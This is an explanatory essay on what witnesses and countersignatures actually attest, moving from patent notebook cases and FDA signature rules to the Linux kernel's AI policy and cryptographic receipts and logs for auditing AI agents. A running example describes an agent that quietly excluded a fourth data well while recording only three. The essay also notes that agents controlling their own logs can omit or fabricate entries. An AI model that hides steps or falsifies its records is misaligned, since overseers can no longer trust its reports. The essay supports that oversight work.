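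In the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals' *Gortatowsky v. Anwar* (1971), the notebook was much weaker. Gortatowsky, whose application Coca-Cola had licensed, claimed to have made emulsions by mixing soft-drink oils with caramel in 1963, before PepsiCo's rival application. Nobody had read or witnessed his notebook pages. He testified that he kept the entries in chronological order only "to a degree" and sometimes left blanks to fill in later. The judges found no adequate evidence even that the notebook had existed and been properly kept at the time. The block that Hughes signed at Dow, with its line about blank spaces, would have dealt with that weakness, but it would not have proved that Gortatowsky made the emulsions.

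*Medichem* involved two drug makers in Barcelona, Medichem and Rolabo, each with a patent on a process for making loratadine, the active ingredient in the allergy drug Claritin. Medichem claimed to have carried out the process in the spring of 1996, before Rolabo's filing date in February 1997. It had dated spectra from nuclear magnetic resonance, another method of identifying molecules, and nobody disputed that these were consistent with loratadine. But the patents claimed a way of making the drug, and a spectrum of the finished product does not show how it was made. The same spectra might have counted for more if the claim had been to the drug itself.

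Medichem's inventors also had notebooks, which nobody had witnessed, and the court gave them minimal weight. The remaining notebook belonged to Lola Casas, a former employee who was not an inventor. She could have been an excellent witness but did not testify. Her notebook was dated, but neither she nor a witness had signed it, and one of the inventors admitted that she and Casas had written in each other's notebooks. The court would therefore have had to rely on an inventor to identify which entries were independent of the inventors. Medichem had also admitted to fraudulently backdating documents about earlier work, which damaged its inventors' credibility.

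The trial court had nevertheless ruled for Medichem. The Federal Circuit reversed, and stated that an unwitnessed notebook cannot by itself prove that the inventor did the work. In the same passage the judges cited *Hahn*, which suggests that a witnessed notebook may not be sufficient either, since Hughes had witnessed Hahn's notebooks.

### Being in the room

The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals held in Gortatowsky's case that even a person's presence in the laboratory does not corroborate the work unless he can also testify to what the inventor did. Leroy Tatum had assisted Gortatowsky in the laboratory by running errands and fetching supplies, and three other people stated in affidavits that Gortatowsky always had Tatum's help when he worked there. Tatum knew that the work involved caramel and corn oil, but he could not say whether caramel was the only ingredient Gortatowsky had added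 to the oils, which was the point of the invention.

A witness's statement that he saw a device also doesn't prove that the device worked. In the Federal Circuit's *In re Garner* (2007), Garner's rivals had filed on 29 May 1998, six days before him, but he claimed to have had a working micromirror device the previous November. He submitted photographs of it, notebook pages that allegedly showed that it worked, and a one-page declaration from John Fondon, who had seen it in Garner's laboratory. As Filewrapper's *Corroboration of reduction to practice must corroborate that invention worked* (2007) explains, the declaration arguably confirmed that Garner had built the device, but Fondon said nothing about whether it worked. Garner lost. Oblon (2008) notes that courts had once accepted some extremely simple inventions without proof of testing, but doubts that they would still do so without at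 least an expert's declaration that no test was necessary.

The Federal Circuit reached the opposite result in *Dionex Softron GmbH v. Agilent Technologies, Inc.* (2023). The invention was a method of operating a liquid chromatograph, an instrument that separates the components of a mixture. Wolfgang Kretz, one of Agilent's inventors, testified that he had successfully tested a prototype by 1 June 2007. Dionex claimed to have had the idea no earlier than that December. Two co-workers, Martin Bäuerle and Manfred Berndt, had worked near Kretz and seen the prototype operate.

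Agilent had very little documentary evidence. Dionex complained that Agilent had produced no laboratory notebooks, photographs or technical drawings from the time. The main document was a diagram of the prototype, in a file last modified in November 2008, well after the date that mattered. Bäuerle testified that the diagram existed in 2007 and showed the prototype's configuration at that time. He was therefore vouching for the document's date, whereas a notebook witness usually relies on the page to support his memory.

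Dionex also challenged Bäuerle's knowledge, because he did not know the prototype's exact hydraulic configuration and had learned some of what he knew from a document Kretz had produced. The judges answered that "such omniscience is unnecessary". Bäuerle had seen the prototype succeed and understood enough to know that it performed every step of the disputed method. Fondon's one-page declaration did not show that he had seen or understood Hahn's work in this way. Agilent won without a notebook witness, whereas Hahn had lost despite having two people who had read his pages.

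### The rule of reason and its limit

Courts reach these different results under one standard, the rule of reason, which lets them weigh all the relevant evidence together. In *Berry*, the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals wrote that there is "no final single formula" for corroboration. The rulings show that judges consider how a witness knows what he is testifying to and whether the inventor had a motive to falsify the disputed detail. They also consider whether the notebook was part of an organised research programme with regular habits, and whether the dates, documents and testimony are consistent.

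Courts weigh a witness's signature along with other evidence. The dissenters in the Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences relied on *Grasselli v. Dewing* (1976), under which a court may find corroboration in the dated signature of a knowledgeable witness, especially when the page comes from an organised research programme that ran over an extended period. *Grasselli* and *Hahn* are easier to reconcile if the programme provides much of the corroboration. Colleagues in such a programme know about samples, schedules and tests from their own work, so the signature is not the only evidence linking the page to the lab work.

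Courts are fairly lenient about how independent the corroborating evidence must be. In *Dionex*, the Federal Circuit repeated that an inventor does not need someone looking over his shoulder, and that not every point needs a source totally independent of him. In *Price v. Symsek* (1993), the court accepted testimony from Christine Price, the company's secretary and a close relative of the inventor, which a lawyer at Oblon called amazing. However, co-inventors cannot corroborate each other.

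Even under the rule of reason, corroboration "must not depend solely on the inventor himself", as the Federal Circuit stated in *Medichem*, quoting *Reese v. Hurst* (1981). Both sides in *Reese* claimed a way of recovering uranium from phosphoric acid. Herbert Katz, one of the inventors on the losing side, had run the crucial experiments alone and in secret in May 1969, and nobody else saw his notebook until the interference had begun. He reported the results over lunch to Walton Rodger, an engineer, who later read them in a letter. Rodger understood the chemistry well enough to doubt one of the three analyses.

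When Rodger testified that the analyses supported what the inventors "had observed", the opposing lawyer objected that he could not know what they had observed. Rodger corrected this to "What they reported to me." An outside laboratory had analysed Katz's samples, but nobody had told it how he had prepared them, and it could not determine this from the samples. The other side, which won, had a laboratory assistant who had performed the decisive test himself, recorded it in his own notebook and kept the laboratory's report.

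### The five statements in court

A witness who states that a record existed by a given date helps to answer the charge that the inventor wrote it later. In the *Price* case, the Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences found that Christine Price's testimony that she had seen a drawing around its printed date was enough to corroborate that the drawing existed then. The affidavits of Hughes and Harris likewise showed only that Hahn's records existed, so they did not corroborate the experiments.

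None of these rulings gave separate weight to a witness's statement that he had read a page. His statement that he understood it can support conception, because he can explain what idea the page contained. It can also help show a reduction to practice if he uses his understanding to interpret data, as Hughes could have done with the infrared spectrum. What he says about the experiment itself still depends on the inventor's report unless he knows something about it from another source.

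Seeing the work happen counts most towards proving a reduction to practice, but the witness must be able to describe what he saw. Tatum was present but could not describe the preparation. Fondon could describe the device but not its operation. Bäuerle could testify that the prototype had worked, and he did not need to know every part of it.

In *Berry*, a colleague also repeated the work. Balthis, a DuPont chemist, discussed the project with Berry and then made sapphire fibres himself between November 1956 and January 1957. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals relied on testimony from Balthis and Berry's supervisor to find that Berry's crystals were strong, nearly perfect and hexagonal. Balthis finished before Union Carbide made its first crystals, so his repetition came early enough to matter for priority.

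These rulings apply to patents and don't bind anyone deciding whether to trust an agent's analysis, but the distinction between a thought and a deed applies there too. A colleague who signs the 42 nM record as "read and understood" would be in much the same position as Hughes, because she would know about the excluded wells only from the record.

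## Second signatures whose meaning is written down: drug laboratories and the Linux kernel

Judges in patent cases had to work out, often years later, what a notebook witness's signature could prove. American drug regulators and the developers of Linux, a free operating system, settled much of this in advance. Each group defined several roles for a second person and wrote down what a person signing in each role claims.

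### Three roles in a drug factory

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug makers to keep a batch record, an account of how they made each batch of a medicine. The record must identify who performed each significant step and who directly supervised or checked it, according to *Batch production and control records* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. If automated equipment performed the step, the record must identify the person who checked that step.

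Suppose an operator weighs out 2.5 kg of an ingredient and tips it into a mixer. A supervisor who stood beside the scale can make the fourth of the five statements, that she saw the work happen. "Checking" is less specific, since a colleague might read the scale's display while the ingredient is still on it, or put the container on a second scale, which would be repeating the work. Any of these satisfies the rule, so if a form has only the words "checked by", a later reader can't tell which one the colleague did.

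Other rules in the same part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) are more specific. When one person adds an ingredient to a batch or calculates the yield, a second person must verify it, and the check on the yield must be independent. In practice, an independent check means doing the arithmetic again, so the second person makes the fifth statement by signing, but only about the calculation.

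The second role is in the laboratory that tests the product. According to the regulation's text on FindLaw, the person who performs a test initials or signs the record, and a second person then signs to show that he has reviewed the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with established standards. The reviewer has to read the records and understand them well enough to judge their accuracy, which includes interpreting any graphs, but he doesn't have to have watched the test. He must work from the original records because a summary could leave out a failed run, but he can't review a run that nobody recorded. The regulation doesn't address how many errors such reviewers catch.

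The third role belongs to the quality control unit, the department with authority to accept or reject a company's products. Under section 211.22(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations, this unit approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. eCFR's *Production record review* also requires the unit to review and approve all production records before the company releases a batch. A quality officer should have read and understood a procedure before approving it. Her approval is not one of the five statements, though, because it also permits the factory to use the procedure, and she has to answer for that decision.

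In 2008 the FDA changed the rules so that one person's check is enough when a machine performs a manufacturing step. Some companies asked for the same change in laboratories, but the FDA refused. In a passage that R&D World quotes, it explained that a person normally starts an automated test, chooses the right equipment and makes sure it works. That person oversees the test, and a second person reviews the records. The researcher in the 42 nM example started the agent and went home, so nobody oversaw the analysis. A colleague who read the record in the morning could fill only the reviewer's role.

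### Witnessing a step and reviewing it later

The FDA distinguishes recording work as it happens from reviewing the record afterwards. In its 2018 guidance on trustworthy records, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, the agency advises companies to ask whether staff document activities "at the time of performance" and whether each activity is attributable to a specific individual. A separate question on the same list is whether anyone reviews the records for accuracy and completeness.

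The timing matters because much of the evidence disappears. Once the 2.5 kg of ingredient is in the mixer, nobody can confirm the weight on the scale. The colleague who checked it on Monday should therefore sign on Monday. If he signs on Friday, he is relying on his memory or on the operator's entry, even if he did look at the scale. A reviewer can still sign on Friday, because he is vouching for the record, which is still there.

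A later reviewer can check only the material they receive. The FDA allows a company to exclude a test result from its decision about a batch if it has a documented and scientifically sound reason, but the quality unit must still receive the original result and the investigation that justified excluding it. A similar rule would have entitled the reviewer of the 42 nM analysis to the readings from all four excluded wells, but she knew of only three.

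### The rule that a signature must state its meaning

Since 1997 the FDA has accepted electronic signatures in place of handwritten ones, on certain conditions. eCFR's *Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". All three must appear both on screen and in printouts.

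The FDA explained its reasons in *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), where it answered comments on the proposed rule. On paper, words such as "approved by" or "performed by" usually make the meaning of a signature clear, and the FDA wanted electronic records to include the same information. One commenter objected that the rule would not protect against inaccurate entries. The agency replied that the rule was meant to create an unambiguous record of who had signed, when, and what the signature meant, so that individuals would be responsible for what they had done, and not to prevent inaccurate entries.

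Another comment was that supervisors should be able to remove their subordinates' signatures and substitute their own. The FDA called this falsification, but did not object to a supervisor adding a signature to endorse a subordinate's work. With both signatures, a reader can tell who did the work and who accepted it.

The agency also considered whether the meaning of a signature could go into a public key certificate, a file that links a person to the key used to verify that person's digital signatures. It did not expect this to work in general, because the same person uses the same key to sign different records for different reasons. An AI system or outside service that countersigned agent records would have the same problem. A valid signature could show which key was used, but a reader would still need to know whether the signer had checked the record or only received it.

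A one-word label for a signature may not be enough either. A reader told BioPharm International that an auditor had criticised his company's documents, which often had as many as ten reviewers. The company gave their names and titles but had not defined what each was supposed to review. "Review" is one of the example meanings in the FDA's rule, so ten signatures with that label could satisfy the rule while every signer assumed that someone else had checked the calculations. The label is useful only if a written procedure defines what the reviewer has to do.

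### AI-written procedures at Purolea

In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, a warning letter dated 2 April 2026, FDA applied its rules on human approval to documents that AI agents had written. Purolea made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. During an inspection in October 2025, its owner told investigators that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which are the instructions a company follows to make each batch.

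The FDA wrote that Purolea had to review the AI-drafted documents for accuracy and compliance with the manufacturing rules, and that its failure to do so violated section 211.22(c). It did not object to the use of AI for drafting. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear anything an agent produces or recommends.

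The investigators also found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means gathering evidence that the process reliably produces what it should. The owner replied that she had not known of this requirement because the AI agent had never told her about it. Reading the agent's documents carefully might not have helped her, since the omission would not necessarily have made them look wrong. A reviewer had to know the regulations from another source to notice it.

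The case is weak evidence about how well human review of AI documents works, because Purolea neglected much more than that review. Investigators saw insects and filth in the building. The company had released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Such a company might well have left a human consultant's procedures unread too. Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA sent its warning letter. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not take the letter to mean that the agency is against AI, and the letter's text supports that interpretation.

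### Europe's draft rule on checking AI output

European regulators are writing a rule, Annex 22, specifically about AI in drug manufacturing. They consulted on a draft between July and October 2025. In meeting notes from February 2026, the European Medicines Agency reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year (EMA (2026)). Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari.

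The consultation draft excludes large language models from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. Companies argued against this exclusion during the consultation, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing it. For less critical uses, the draft requires qualified people to check that the output is suitable.

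Pharmaceutical Online quotes two clauses on human review. Clause 3.3 applies when a model's output informs a person's decision and the company has therefore tested the model less thoroughly. The company must then write down the operator's responsibility, and it should monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 requires records of the operator's work. The requirement "may imply a consistent review and/or test of every output from the model", depending on how critical the use is and how well the company has tested the model.

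"Review and/or test" covers two claims. Someone who reviews an output reads it and judges whether it makes sense, while someone who tests it compares it with a result obtained another way. A company that follows the draft would need its own form to show which of these the operator did.

Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified deviations (departures from the expected procedure) by risk. The quality team reviewed and approved every classification but still missed a serious error. When Bhandari and the client later compared several months of results, they found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk, though some should have been high risk. The developers had trained the model on data from a site that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and gave a lower score when it did not find them.

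Each approver could honestly have signed that the classification in front of him looked reasonable. The pattern became visible only when someone compared the classifications, which was not part of the job of approving a single one. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data was not used to train it. This is one consultant's account of one client, so it can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that approving every item is different from checking the process that produces them.

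### Signed-off-by, Reviewed-by and Tested-by

The kernel is the central part of Linux, and developers propose changes to it, called patches, by email. A maintainer, the developer responsible for part of the code, decides whether to accept each patch. People who vouch for a patch do so in tags, short lines below its description that give a role, a name and an email address. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* defines what each tag means.

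*Signed-off-by* certifies where the patch came from. The signer agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that he wrote the patch or otherwise has the right to submit it under an open-source licence. Maintainers who pass the patch on add their own sign-offs, so the tags also record the route it took. A sign-off does not certify that the code works, so a developer can truthfully sign off on a faulty patch if he had the right to submit it.

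*Reviewed-by* has a longer definition, called the reviewer's statement of oversight. The reviewer states that he carried out a technical review, reported any problems to the author and was satisfied with the response. He also states that he believes the patch is worthwhile and knows of no issue that should keep it out of the kernel. He does not guarantee that the patch will achieve its purpose or work properly in a given situation. In terms of the five statements, he attests that he has read and understood the patch, and he adds an opinion about it. The disclaimer is sensible, since careful reading can't establish how code will behave on every machine.

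*Tested-by* means that the named person successfully tested the patch in some environment. This tag is the closest to the fifth statement because the tester has run the code herself, though she has not repeated the work of writing it. She does not need to have read the code, and a change that works on her laptop could still fail on a server. None of the three tags means that anyone watched the author write the code. Maintainers have little need for such a claim, since they can run the code themselves.

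According to the Linux kernel documentation, an author who substantially revises a patch should remove earlier *Reviewed-by* and *Tested-by* tags, because they may no longer apply. Somebody who countersigned an agent's report would need similar protection if the agent later rewrote it.

### The kernel's rule for AI tools

Under the Linux kernel's current documentation, *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent may not add a *Signed-off-by* tag, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

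The sign-off is therefore expected to mean more than its certificate states, since the certificate concerns the right to submit code and does not mention reviewing it. A developer who signs off on AI-generated code without reading it breaks the kernel's rule on AI, but he has not necessarily certified anything false. If the kernel's developers wanted his signature to be evidence that he had read the code, they would need to add that claim to the certificate or create a separate tag for it.

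The same page says that an AI assistant looking for bugs should try to write a program that reproduces the bug, then build the fix and verify that it works. If it could not do one of these things, it must say so, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. It must leave the result for a human to review and never send anything itself. The page forbids agents to use *Signed-off-by* but does not mention *Reviewed-by* or *Tested-by*.

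Until October 2026 the kernel also had a tag, *Assisted-by*, for disclosing the use of AI. An earlier version of its documentation asked contributors to name the tool and the model version. In July, Brauner (2026, *coding-assistants*) proposed to stop asking for specific models, arguing that naming them gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. The developer who circulated his proposal noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before accepting patches. The next version of the documentation asked only for the word "LLM" (large language model).

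Developers agreed at a meeting on 8 October to drop the *Assisted-by* tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only about 10% of patches had carried it, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing how many patches involved AI. Some contributors did not know about the tag and others left it out deliberately, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Although the tag's meaning was clear, its absence didn't show whether a contributor had written the patch by hand or used AI without disclosing it. By contrast, any maintainer who checks can see when a sign-off is missing.

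### When people sign without doing the work

People can sign a precise statement as carelessly, or as dishonestly, as a vague one. In one FDA enforcement case, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that a company's chief quality officer admitted to providing false manufacturing records and falsifying data in a logbook. This is worse than a reviewer signing without looking, and the officer was a senior member of the function that is supposed to catch falsification. Detailed rules about who signs for what did not prevent it. The FDA had conceded in 1997 that determined individuals might find a way around its safeguards.

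A written meaning helps mostly when somebody later doubts the signature, because it gives them a claim to test. If a supervisor signed that she had directly supervised a weighing at 9:10 on Monday, a door log showing that she arrived at eleven would contradict her. The same log would be useless for checking David Hughes, who signed Stephen Hahn's polymer notebook as read and understood, because he could have read it anywhere and at any time. A signature with no stated meaning is even harder to test, since the signer can decide later what he meant by it.

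Some clear statements are still hard to verify. A signature doesn't show whether a reviewer understood a page, and if an investigator questions him later, he may have forgotten it or studied it again. A better form would require him to record something he could not easily produce without doing the work, such as the yield he recalculated or a discrepancy he found and how the author resolved it. He could still copy the yield from the author's page, so he should include the working for any independent calculation.

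For the 42 nM result, a colleague could write: "I read all the tool outputs in this record and checked the three listed exclusions against the written rule. I did not open the raw readings." If someone later discovered the fourth excluded well, her statement would still be true, and the laboratory would know that nobody had yet compared the analysis with the raw data. If she had written only "reviewed", the laboratory might have assumed that she had made that comparison.

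## Timestamps, cosigned logs and receipts signed outside the agent

A colleague's statement of exactly what she checked in the 42 nM record is not much use if someone can replace the file afterwards. A seal is the digital equivalent of a notebook's ink and numbered pages. It is a hash chain or signature that reveals any change made after sealing.

### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Someone who kept only the hash can therefore tell later whether a file is the original.

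A digital signature connects a file to a key. The signer computes it from the file with a private key that only she should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the key and that exact file, but the check doesn't show whether the signer or a thief used the private key.

A hash chain does the same job for a record that grows. Suppose the harness in the 42 nM example writes three entries overnight:

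1. Loaded the readings from 96 wells.
2. Excluded three wells under the written rule.
3. Fitted the curve, with a result of 42 nM.

The harness hashes the first entry, then hashes each later entry together with the previous hash. If H is the hash function and a plus sign joins two pieces of text, then three entries give h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(entry 2 + h₁) and h₃ = H(entry 3 + h₂), so h₃ depends on all three. If someone edits the second entry a week later, h₂ and h₃ both change, and a colleague who noted down the original h₃ will see that the last hash no longer matches.

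The chain protects the record from the company that runs the harness only if someone outside the company has the last hash, h₃. Otherwise, the company can edit the second entry, recalculate two hashes in a fraction of a second and produce a new chain that passes every check. If it also holds the signing key, it can sign the new chain.

Even that would not reveal the fourth excluded well, because the harness never wrote an entry for it. The three existing entries all have correct hashes.

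### Dates and second signatures

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, describes how a time-stamping service can date a file without reading it. The customer sends the service only the file's hash. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back.

A dishonest service could still sell a customer a false date. Haber and Stornetta proposed two defences. In the first, each new certificate includes part of the previous customer's, so a backdated certificate would have to fit into a sequence that other customers already hold. In the second, the file's hash determines which other people must sign the date, so a cheat cannot choose accomplices. Companies have sold timestamps since the 1990s.

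A timestamp attests that a file with a given hash existed by the stated time. Anyone who still has the file can show that it has not changed since. The timestamp does not show how much earlier the file was made, who wrote it, or whether there were other versions. A laboratory could stamp one report that gives 42 nM and another that gives 61 nM on the same evening, and later produce whichever suited it. That would be harder with a bound notebook, which would contain both pages.

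A cryptographic countersignature is a second party's digital signature on something that a first party has already signed. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a format for countersignatures, RFC 9338, in 2022. The second party signs the first party's message and signature together, which shows that the first signature came before the second. RFC 9338 does not define what the second party must have checked, so a countersigner who means "I read this record" has to write that in a field that her signature covers. Otherwise her signature lacks the stated meaning that the FDA requires of electronic signatures.

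### Witnesses that never read an entry

A transparency log is a public list that lets its operator add entries but not remove them unnoticed. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root, which depends on every entry. To prove that a particular entry is in a log of a million, the operator needs to supply only about twenty hashes, from which a reader can recalculate the root. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, and Rekor, a log of software signatures, both work this way and are in use.

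The operator could still keep two lists and show one to a regulator and the other to a customer, each with a valid root. To guard against this, a log witness keeps a record of the last root it signed and checks that a new root extends the same list before signing it. *Agent Record* (Maintainer, 2026) proposes a registry for agents whose witnesses must be independent of the registry and publish their countersignatures outside its control. Readers then accept a root only if witnesses they trust have signed it.

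A log witness therefore attests that everyone who relies on its signature sees the same consistent list. It does not need to read the entries, and cannot if they are encrypted. A consistent log can still contain a false report. The log witness has little in common with Simmons, the DuPont colleague who watched Kenneth Berry make sapphire fibres and signed his notebook. *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) uses "witness" in a sense even further from Simmons's role. Its "witness root" is a value that anyone can recalculate to check that a record of an agent's run has not changed.

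### The IETF draft on agent conversations

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common file format for agent records. The format has fields for messages, tool calls, tool results, the model's reasoning and system events, with a signature covering the whole record. Slides for an IETF meeting advertised it as "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

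Birkholz and colleagues claim much less in the draft's security section. They write that a valid signature establishes who produced the record but does not guarantee that the contents are true. Nobody can detect a change made before signing. The times in the record rest on the signer's word, so anyone who needs independent dates should use a time-stamping service or a transparency log. An agent that controls its own recording can leave entries out or make them up. The slides seem to present the format's aim as something a signature can achieve.

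The format requires the signer to wait until the conversation ends or reaches a defined checkpoint. If the harness in the 42 nM example signed only in the morning, anyone with access to the record could have edited it at midnight without leaving a trace. More frequent checkpoints would shorten the time in which such edits are possible. The draft also has an optional field for the tool that wrote the record, separate from the agent that did the work, which helps a reader judge whether the same party controlled both.

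Birkholz and colleagues posted a revised version on 31 August 2026 that keeps the warning about signatures and truth. The format is still only a proposal, as is another IETF draft that builds on it. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it, and the IETF asks people to cite drafts only as work in progress.

### Receipts from the service that takes the call

Marc Selner's emails were good evidence partly because a mail server had dated them. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, wants to create this kind of evidence deliberately. In his protocol, Sello, the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt for it. Suppose a laboratory's agent orders a compound from a supplier that uses Sello:

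1. The laboratory gives the agent an authorisation token, a signed file that permits it to call services. The token contains the laboratory's public encryption key, and the agent cannot substitute another key without breaking the token's signature.
2. The agent presents the token with its order. The supplier checks the token and accepts or refuses the order.
3. The supplier writes a receipt, encrypts it so that only the laboratory can read it, and signs it with the supplier's own key.
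4. The supplier sends the receipt to a public transparency log whose roots independent witnesses cosign. The log returns a proof that the receipt is in it.
5. Later, the laboratory asks the log for every receipt that carries the hash of its token. It checks the proofs and signatures and decrypts the contents.

The agent never holds a key that could sign a receipt, so it can't forge one. Neither can the company that runs it.

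Each receipt contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, a hash of what the agent sent, a hash of what the service returned, the outcome (success, error or denied) and the time. A service may add its own fields. Because the receipt contains hashes instead of the order, the laboratory needs its own copy of the order to hash and compare. If the agent's record lists 5 mg and the hashes don't match, the laboratory knows that the supplier received something else, but can't tell from the receipt what it was.

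On Figuera's laptop, with a simulated log, a complete receipt took up 467 bytes, and the service created one in about half a millisecond of computing time, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle.

The supplier makes the fourth of the five statements, that it saw the work happen, but only about the part that reached it. *The Witnessed Execution Protocol (WEXP)* (Sergeev and Ikher, 2026), an individual IETF draft, distinguishes evidence that a call arrived from evidence that the service carried it out. For example, a receipt for an accepted order does not prove that the vial left the warehouse. Even evidence of execution does not show that the result was correct or lasting.

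The biggest limitation Figuera acknowledges is that no service had adopted Sello in 2026 or had a reason to. He suggests that regulators could require receipts, payment systems could refuse to settle without them, or customers could pay more for services that issue them. None of this has happened, so Sello is still a design with working sample code.

An agent also produces no receipts if it calls no participating service, so an empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it worked elsewhere. In the case of the 42 nM result, the agent removed the fourth well by running a command on a table in its own working folder, so no outside service received the call or could have signed a receipt for it. Sello is much better suited to agents that buy things, send messages or query other companies' databases than to agents that analyse local files.

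A service can also collude with whoever runs the agent and sign a false receipt. Figuera proposes comparing receipts across services, because an action that really involved several of them should have left a receipt with each. This comparison does not help when an action involved only one service.

Finally, the log might return only ten of twenty matching receipts. All ten would pass every check, and the laboratory would have no sign that the others existed. The laboratory could download and search the entire log, or ask services to submit each receipt to several logs. The log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, but the current version of Sello does not include this.

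The log is more useful for dates. Someone who steals the supplier's key can put any date on a receipt, but cannot backdate its arrival in the log. Sello therefore uses the log's time to decide which receipts to reject after the supplier cancels a stolen key. Receipts that the thief submitted before the cancellation date still pass.

### Receipts from the agent's own operator

Most proposals leave the signing key with the operator, the company that runs the agent. Among the seven rival systems Figuera surveyed, Agent Receipts has the agent's platform sign. Pipelock uses a separate program that the operator installs beside the agent, and third-party signing is only planned. AgentROA uses a gateway at the edge of the operator's network and sends its receipts to a transparency log. Signet comes closest to Sello because the server that receives the call signs the response with its own key, but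 Signet has no public log. Figuera compared these systems with his own and scored them on the four properties that define it. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), another IETF draft, also has the operator issue the signed record.

An operator's receipt can still be useful. If a separate program that the agent cannot reach writes the receipts, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page may take over the agent but cannot rewrite them. A public log makes it hard for the operator to withdraw a receipt later. But the operator chooses which receipts to submit, and it can sign false ones.

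Operators can also see more than outside services can. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a layer between the agent and its tools that checks each action before it happens, can block it, and then records the action, its context, the decision and the outcome. One version monitors the computer's operating system, so in principle it could catch the command that removed the fourth well. This layer would probably be more useful than Sello to a laboratory looking for its own agent's mistakes, but not to a customer who suspects the laboratory of hiding something, if the laboratory runs the layer.

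An operator might answer such a customer by proving that its computers run approved recording software. Morrow and Sogomonian (2026) point out in *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* that evidence that a system was trustworthy at one moment does not address whether it performed a claimed action. The operator might instead add a second signature. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a format that lets the caller cosign a receipt for a tool call. How much a second signature adds depends on who controls the second key. Sergeev and Ikher warn that a different key, signer or organisation name is not enough to establish independence. A company could, for example, give the second key to a subsidiary that it runs from the same server room.

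### "A person approves every external email"

When several records are available, an auditor needs to know which of them would settle a claim. In the chapter *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (October 2026), Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding, all before anyone gives a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

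An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says "a person approves every external email". Its policy requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand on the firm's authorisation server, and it must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. One grant may cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. The auditable claim is that every external email the agent sent with an attachment in March 2026 met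 this policy.

That claim is narrower than the firm's original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments. Even a verdict of "supported" would not show that the original statement is true, so a buyer who sees one should read the claim it refers to.

Three records bear on the claim: the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass. Zhao varies what the auditor finds in them.

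If she has only the agent's settings, she can see that the firm configured an approval step and that the agent is allowed to write to any address. She cannot tell whether the claim about March is true, because settings don't record what the agent did.

With all three logs, she can trace individual emails. For one email, the agent's log lists a grant, the authorisation server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs. That email complied with the policy, but she can't confirm the claim until she has matched all the others.

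On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address, and the gateway delivered the email. The agent's log has a confirmation from the chat window under a user's account, but no grant. The authorisation server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant covering the email either, so this one email contradicts the claim. An IETF working-group draft that Zhao uses likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

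The verdict is that the press email broke the written policy, which required more than a click. This would surprise someone who read the firm's sentence in its ordinary sense, because a person may well have clicked the button for that email, and many people would call that approval. None of the three logs shows whether the person understood what he was sending.

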